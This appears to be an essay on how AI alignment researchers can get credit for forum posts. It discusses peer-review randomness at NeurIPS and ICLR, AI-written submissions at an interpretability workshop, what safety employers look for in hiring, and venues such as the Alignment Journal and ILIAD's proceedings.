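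The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about the papers that had split the committees, the reviewers said in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had noticed close earlier work or an incorrect proof that the other had missed. The experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement a little, because some authors replied in detail only to the committee that liked their paper more.

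Reviewers seem to be better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. Seven years later, they found almost no correlation (0.05) between the scores of 414 accepted papers and their citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the field should put less weight on top-tier conference papers when judging individual researchers.

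*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that review scores at ICLR 2020 correlated with citations mostly because accepted papers get more attention. The correlation was only 0.17 among accepted posters, 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers, and about zero among spotlights and talks.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) studied 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected. The papers with the highest average scores later did better than a random selection, while those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did only about as well as a random selection. One enthusiastic review is therefore weak evidence that a rejected paper will do well later.

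Researchers disagree about whether acceptance has become more random. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) simulates the conference from its public first-round ratings. In this model, if ICLR 2023 had repeated its reviewing, 56% of the accepted papers would have been accepted again, compared with 47% for ICLR 2027. The modeled risk of rejection for a paper that truly belongs in the top tenth rose from 13% to 25% over the same period.

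These percentages depend on how many papers a conference accepts, since even a lottery would repeat some choices. If *a* is the acceptance rate and *r* is the share of accepted papers that a second committee would accept, a fairer measure is

agreement beyond chance = (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

This measure is 0 for a lottery and 1 for perfect agreement. NeurIPS 2021 scores 0.35. At the 32% acceptance rate that Arbuzov and colleagues use, ICLR 2023 scores 0.36 and ICLR 2027 scores 0.22. They attribute most of the latest fall to ICLR using a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

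The comparison is inexact because NeurIPS compared final decisions, while the simulation uses ratings from before authors had replied, and ICLR hasn't yet announced its 2027 decisions. The paper also promotes a new reviewing system that its authors designed. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used final scores from ICLR 2017 to 2025 and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend. Both could be right, because Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend in final scores up to 2025, and their largest drop came after that. An employer can reasonably treat a 2023 acceptance much like a 2021 one, but should be more cautious about ICLR 2027.

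### What does "accepted at a workshop" mean now?

Many newcomers will get their first acceptance from a workshop. One of the most relevant to alignment is the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which has run at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the NeurIPS edition attracted more than 600 people.

In August 2026, the workshop's programme chairs published an analysis of its growth. Submissions had risen from 143 to 320 to 801, with only seven months between the last two editions. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six.

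The chairs suspected that AI tools caused some of this. Though experts in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. Before review, they used software to look for AI-written abstracts and invented references, then checked each flagged paper themselves. They rejected 59 of the 801 at this stage, all for incomprehensible abstracts or blatantly made-up citations.

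The chairs also ran every paper and review through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It divides a text into chunks and scores each one, and the chairs counted a chunk as AI-written if it scored above 0.75. Papers with more flagged text did worse, and the most heavily flagged were accepted much less often than papers that appeared to be human-written. Over 90% of the spotlight papers had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. When the chairs asked for permission to quote high-scoring abstracts, nearly all the authors refused.

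Pangram's scores measure only writing style. A researcher who ran careful experiments and had Claude write them up would get a high score, while someone who had an AI agent do the whole project and then rewrote the text by hand would get a low one. Scores for reviews are less precise, since a review often has only a few chunks and one mistake can change its score a lot. Pangram's chief executive donated the computing credits for the analysis, which is a minor reason for caution.

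Nearly all the 2024 reviews seemed to be human-written. In 2026, half the reviews had at least one chunk flagged as AI-written, and 17% were flagged throughout. If each paper had three reviews and the fully flagged reviews were spread at random, about 43% of papers would have at least one (1 − 0.83³).

This matters because AI-written reviews gave AI-written papers higher scores. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-written papers with at least one review of each kind, and the AI-written reviews scored them 1.38 points higher on average. One such review out of three would raise a paper's average by 0.46 points, which could get a borderline paper accepted. But 24 papers is a small sample, and reviewers who rely on AI may be less careful or less expert than those who don't.

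The chairs also changed what acceptance means. The workshop had room for roughly 200 posters, so in 2026 they introduced virtual posters for papers that were good enough but didn't fit. Those 200 places were enough for about a quarter of submissions, close to the acceptance rate of the main NeurIPS conference. If the chairs had accepted another 200 papers as virtual posters, for example, about half of submissions would have been accepted. A virtual poster is also less likely to lead to a conversation with a future colleague or employer.

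"Accepted at a workshop" is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2024, unless the author says which tier the paper was in. A spotlight is good evidence that a person wrote most of the text and that experts liked the paper. Not getting a spotlight is only weak evidence against a paper if workshop spotlights depend as much on luck as spotlights did at NeurIPS in 2021.

### What do employers and funders look at?

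For junior jobs, employers seem to care most about whether someone they trust has worked with the candidate. MATS Research called this the "dominant hiring signal" after its 2025 interviews with employers and funders, who considered it far more informative than credentials, job interviews or even publications. They also said ordinary academic references were little use, because every professor calls their students brilliant. MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since its fellowship provides this kind of reference. But it also reported the employers' complaint that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently.

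Public work still helps job applicants, even when it is informal. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises a survey of people running leading organisations in the field, who strongly recommended publishing projects, blogs, posts and even comments to show that an applicant can do the work and is proactive and reasonable. The summary doesn't mention peer review. However, the survey covered many kinds of job, and a research team may be more interested in papers than a team hiring for operations.

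Neel Nanda's career shows how much informal work can help a researcher. Nanda once wrote a blog post every day for a month, and some of those posts helped start the field of mechanistic interpretability. Nanda now leads a safety team at Google DeepMind. But it is much harder to hear about people who wrote as many posts and didn't find a job.

Some employers test applicants directly. METR uses some combination of coding tests, take-home tasks, interviews and a paid trial of about two days. Google DeepMind's alignment team wrote in its 2026 hiring post that it especially wants people who share its mission, take the initiative and work well in a team. It chooses whom to interview based on a CV and a short note about why they would fit. The post doesn't list publications as a requirement, but a paper on the CV might still help someone get an interview.

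A paper can help a candidate in an interview. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* warns candidates to expect detailed questions about their own projects, such as what they would do differently and what other experiments they would have liked to run. Someone who has replied to a reviewer or written a careful section on limitations has already thought about such questions. A candidate could prepare just as well by answering critical comments on a forum post, if the post received any.

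Publications matter more for senior jobs. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a typical research lead as a recognised expert "with the publications and collaborations to show for it". BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, combined several employers' answers into this profile, so it isn't any one employer's requirement. The profile also doesn't specify whether a widely read preprint would do instead of a conference paper.

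Funders have said even less in public. Some took part in the MATS interviews, but MATS didn't report their answers separately. David Krueger has suggested that funders should insist on legible outputs, but that doesn't show what they do. Grantmakers elsewhere have trouble judging proposals consistently. Wang describes an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them. A funder whose judgements vary that much could use a conference acceptance as a second opinion, as long as it doesn't treat a rejection as proof that the work is bad.

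## Could one version serve both purposes?

Several people have tried to get informal writing reviewed or credited like a paper without making its authors write everything twice. Some have changed the file format, some have reviewed the forum posts themselves, and others have set up venues with looser rules than a conference. The most ambitious attempt is the Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026. It accepts PDFs made with any software, but it still expects a preprint and turns away much of the experimental work that fellowship scholars produce.

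### Exporting the post as it stands

LessWrong shelved its PDF export. One user had already written a short script that did something similar, and used it for about six months, mostly because they preferred reading on paper.

Exporting a forum post to a paper format saves the hours spent on layout, but it doesn't add related work, experiments or review. It also wouldn't reliably have got posts onto arXiv, which refused Nanda's post even though it was in LaTeX.

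Another user asked whether somebody else could choose, format and upload suitable posts, so that authors could avoid the work altogether. A reader doubted that arXiv would welcome an account that submitted papers by many unrelated people. arXiv now limits how many submissions each person can make per month, which makes such a service impractical for one person to run.

### Reviewing posts on the forum

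If forum posts had organised review, researchers wouldn't need to convert them into papers. An early proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, argued that researchers who publish only on arXiv or the Alignment Forum struggle to get deep feedback. A commenter with several physics papers wasn't sure that peer review would help, because the only useful feedback a referee had ever given them was pointing out a typo. The discussion moved towards a smaller experiment that would give safety researchers public feedback without a journal.

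Volunteers tried publicly reviewing a few Alignment Forum posts. One reader worried that public reviews would make authors uncomfortable enough to write less. A reviewer replied that people who publish on an open forum should value a thoughtful response, but agreed that notifying authors first was good policy.

A larger attempt used LessWrong's annual review. For the vote on posts from 2021, the organisers asked alignment researchers to write reviews, and users nominated 88 alignment posts. *Review AI Alignment posts* described this as a test bed and a stopgap until the field had something better.

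One participant thought that detailed criticism was most useful soon after publication, while a judgement about a post's importance could wait two years. By the time of an annual review, the authors have often moved on to other work, so they are unlikely to run a missing control experiment.

Rohin Shah doubted that forum reviewers would engage with details, though he had written several technical reviews in the comments over the previous six months. He guessed that his reviews were worth little to anyone except the posts' authors. But as a reader, he found other people's detailed reviews helpful because they showed where the evidence was weaker than it first appeared.

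One of the organisers suggested publishing the top-voted posts in something like a journal, with short notes from researchers who disagreed with them. Authors would not have had to rewrite anything. But forum users would still have chosen the contents by voting, which is unlikely to impress a university hiring committee.

The Unjournal separates review from publication in another way, by paying experts to evaluate research that is already public. In The Unjournal's planning notes (2026), David Manheim proposed fast peer review for documents that normally get none, such as technical reports and model cards (developers' accounts of what a model can do and how they tested it). Lorenzo Pacchiardi suggested asking reviewers to spend one hour on a question that a paper's conclusion depends on. The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026) also covers whether the group should evaluate more technical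 AI safety work without duplicating the Alignment Journal. These were only ideas in April 2026, but an hour of expert review on one claim would suit many forum posts.

### Why Distill stopped

Distill, an online machine learning journal that began in 2017, published peer-reviewed articles designed for the web, many with diagrams that readers could manipulate. Authors didn't have to fit their ideas into a conference template, but they often did more work, because making a good interactive diagram means writing a small piece of software.

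In July 2021, Distill's editors suspended the journal for a year and warned that the break could become indefinite. They were volunteers, and the work had burnt them out. They also doubted that articles like Distill's needed a journal, since authors could publish them on their own websites. Their roles also conflicted, because they wanted to help authors improve their articles but had to judge impartially whether to accept them.

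In *An Alignment Journal*, the Alignment Journal's founders plan web pages that adjust to a phone screen. They don't plan to include interactive content because they think it would take a lot of effort for a modest benefit. They also plan to have paid staff convert accepted papers for the web.

The ICLR conference continues a simpler version of the idea in its Blogposts track, which started in 2022. The track sends web articles to reviewers and publishes the accepted ones on an official site. Authors write in Markdown, a plain-text format that LessWrong also supports, so they don't need LaTeX.

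The track is mainly for articles that explain, reproduce or criticise existing research. Its first call barred authors from writing about their own papers. A fellowship scholar who has re-examined a published steering method might have a suitable post, but a scholar with a new method would normally need to write a conference paper. The rules have changed from year to year, so authors should check the current call.

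### What ILIAD's proceedings tested

ILIAD is a conference on the mathematical side of alignment, first held in 2024. Its proceedings are meant to bridge the gap between the Alignment Forum and academia (ILIAD, 2025). The first issue contained nine workshop papers, and a second issue came from the 2025 conference, called ODYSSEY.

The organisers were relaxed about novelty. One explained in the comments on Gietelink Oldenziel's *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that they asked whether a paper was worth writing, meaning that at least a few researchers would find it much more useful than what already existed. This standard suits ideas that have circulated informally for years. For example, an ODYSSEY paper by Abram Demski proves results about a decision theory that Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009.

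Authors still had to write a paper, so the proceedings saved them little work. The experiment was in how papers were reviewed. *An Alignment Journal* gives reviewers' pay as $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a "reviewer abstract", a short guide that appears beside the authors' own abstract. Reviewing cost about $850 per paper, with an average of 2.5 reviews each.

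The reviewer abstracts include things that authors tend to leave out. In his abstract for Demski's paper, Daniel Herrmann warns that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". Another describes a result by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of earlier work. The organisers had feared arguments between authors and reviewers over the wording, but there were very few.

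The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. This may mean that payment should depend on the whole exchange, or that people work faster before a deadline. When the organisers described the trial, they hadn't yet paid or surveyed the reviewers. They also had no unpaid comparison group, so the trial can't show that money improved the reviews.

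### What the Alignment Journal asks of authors

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the Alignment Journal's managing editors, have built on the ILIAD trial. The journal's eight senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician well known on the forums. Authors had needed an invitation to submit, but *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) announced on 22 October that anyone could.

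Authors can send the journal a preprint in any format. For accepted papers, it prefers LaTeX, Markdown or a similar format, but also takes Word documents and PDFs. An author could therefore write a paper in Markdown, post it on LessWrong and submit a PDF of the same text.

That text still has to be a good paper. The editors want sound arguments, serious caveats stated prominently, such as in the abstract, and enough detail for others to reproduce the results. The journal's rules would have removed the struggle with LaTeX from Rice's 89-hour conversion, but not the work on new writing, figures and citations. If the median formatting times from other sciences apply, the rules would save between four and 14 hours.

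A forum post alone isn't enough either, because the Alignment Journal requires a signed copy on arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. LessWrong, OSF and Zenodo aren't on the list. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't allow. Computer science surveys and position papers need this exception because arXiv accepts them only after peer review, and the journal would otherwise require the arXiv copy first.

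The exception may not help someone who has a permitted type of paper but can't find an endorser. They could put a philosophical paper on PhilPapers instead. For a machine learning paper, they would have to email the editors and ask.

The journal encourages preprints, so an earlier forum post shouldn't cause problems. It also plans to let reviewers see authors' names, so a signed post can't compromise anonymous review, as it might at a conference. The journal is archival, but authors can submit an expanded version of a workshop or conference paper if they disclose the earlier one and explain what is new. Adding omitted proofs or a few more references won't be enough.

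### Which posts would suit the journal?

The founders want work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted by a machine learning conference. They ask whether a claim would still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong" can meet this standard. The editors also invite negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why they failed.

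The journal's editors don't insist on strict novelty, and will accept work that explains or combines existing ideas if it meets their other standards. This helps people who write long conceptual posts. The Goodhart's law paper, which classifies ways a measure can fail, seems like the kind of work the editors want.

Many experimental posts don't. The editors decline the following without review:

- interpretability results that report what is inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
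- tests of a model's abilities or tendencies with no theoretical or conceptual advance
- papers that mainly present a benchmark or dataset
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- surveys without deep synthesis, and research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

This list would probably have counted against the refusal paper and both steering papers, although all three had large audiences. The journal does welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, but a typical fellowship project that finds something interesting in one open model would fit better at a workshop or conference.

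A reader of *An Alignment Journal* asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, and the organisers called this a big question. The scope they later published includes decision theory and moral philosophy, but only if the argument advances people's understanding of AI rather than just mentioning it.

### Paying for careful reviews

The journal's published plans propose paying a reviewer according to a formula like this:

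payment in dollars = *q* × (100 + 20*n*) + 100*w* + 300*s*

Here *n* is the number of pages excluding appendices, *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, and *w* is how many weeks before a four-week deadline the reviewer finishes. The last term is a bonus for writing the reviewer abstract, with *s* equal to 1 for the person who writes it and 0 for everyone else. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, one week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500.

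The founders expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, at no charge to authors. They compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce a typical American research paper. If the reviewers caught a serious mistake, their work would help protect most of that investment.

The founders list several ways the scheme could go wrong. Reviewers may argue with editors over what counts as excellent, and outsiders may suspect researchers of passing philanthropic money to their friends. Many government scientists, and foreign students on some visas, can't accept payment, though they could have it donated to charity.

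Reviewers would stay anonymous until the journal accepts the paper, and the journal would then normally publish their names. Reviewers can also sign the abstract, which the journal now calls a "review summary". Authors who can't accept its wording can withdraw the paper. For someone without academic credentials, a summary signed by a respected expert might be worth more than acceptance, because readers can see exactly what the expert thought was good.

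The journal also lists papers on its website while they are under review, so that researchers can volunteer to review them. Anyone who notices a paper disappear from the list can guess that the editors rejected it or the authors withdrew it.

### How far has the journal got?

On the day it opened to everyone, the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review and none published. Together the four needed nine reviewers and had three, and two of the papers had none yet. One of the other two was a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

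The founders have promised in *An Alignment Journal* to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. The website gave no turnaround times at launch, and four papers would have been too few for a useful average. A four-week deadline for first reports wouldn't guarantee a quick decision, since the ILIAD reviewers slowed down after their first reports.

The journal's permanence also depends partly on funding. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for its first year, with some help from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The founders admit that the project could fail, but say accepted papers will stay online even if it does. In that case, an author would still have a citable paper but might have to explain to employers what the journal was.

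### Can a laboratory's name replace review?

Researchers at large AI companies often avoid this problem. They write up an early result once, in whatever form suits it, and their salaries don't depend on a conference accepting it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish informal results on their own research blogs, while Google DeepMind's safety researchers mostly post theirs directly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

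When OpenAI introduced its alignment blog, a commenter on LessWrong suggested that Google DeepMind should have one too. A DeepMind researcher saw little benefit for readers. A separate site attaches the company's brand to a post, which builds the company's reputation and may bring the post more attention. But a brand helps weak research get attention as much as strong research, so the researcher considered it a drawback for informal results that nobody had checked thoroughly. The commenter was persuaded and withdrew the suggestion. Another reader asked OpenAI to copy its posts to the forums, where that reader was more likely to see them, and an OpenAI employee agreed.

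This is a good argument against treating a company blog as a form of review. Branding may still be useful to readers, who can reasonably pay more attention to a team whose earlier results have held up. But they could also identify the team from the authors' names on a forum post.

One version isn't always enough, even for a large company. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote two posts about a paper on reward hacking, which is when an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The LessWrong post was for people who worked on AI safety full-time, and the post on the company's Medium blog was for machine learning researchers with some interest in the subject.

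Researchers without a well-known employer can publish in the same places, or on a personal website that Google Scholar may index, but they can't count on the same readers. A rough note from Anthropic reaches people who already follow the team, while an equally good note from a newcomer may get no comments, and the newcomer still needs something to show an employer. A scholar with a well-known mentor as co-author can get some of that attention during the fellowship, but won't have it on the next project.
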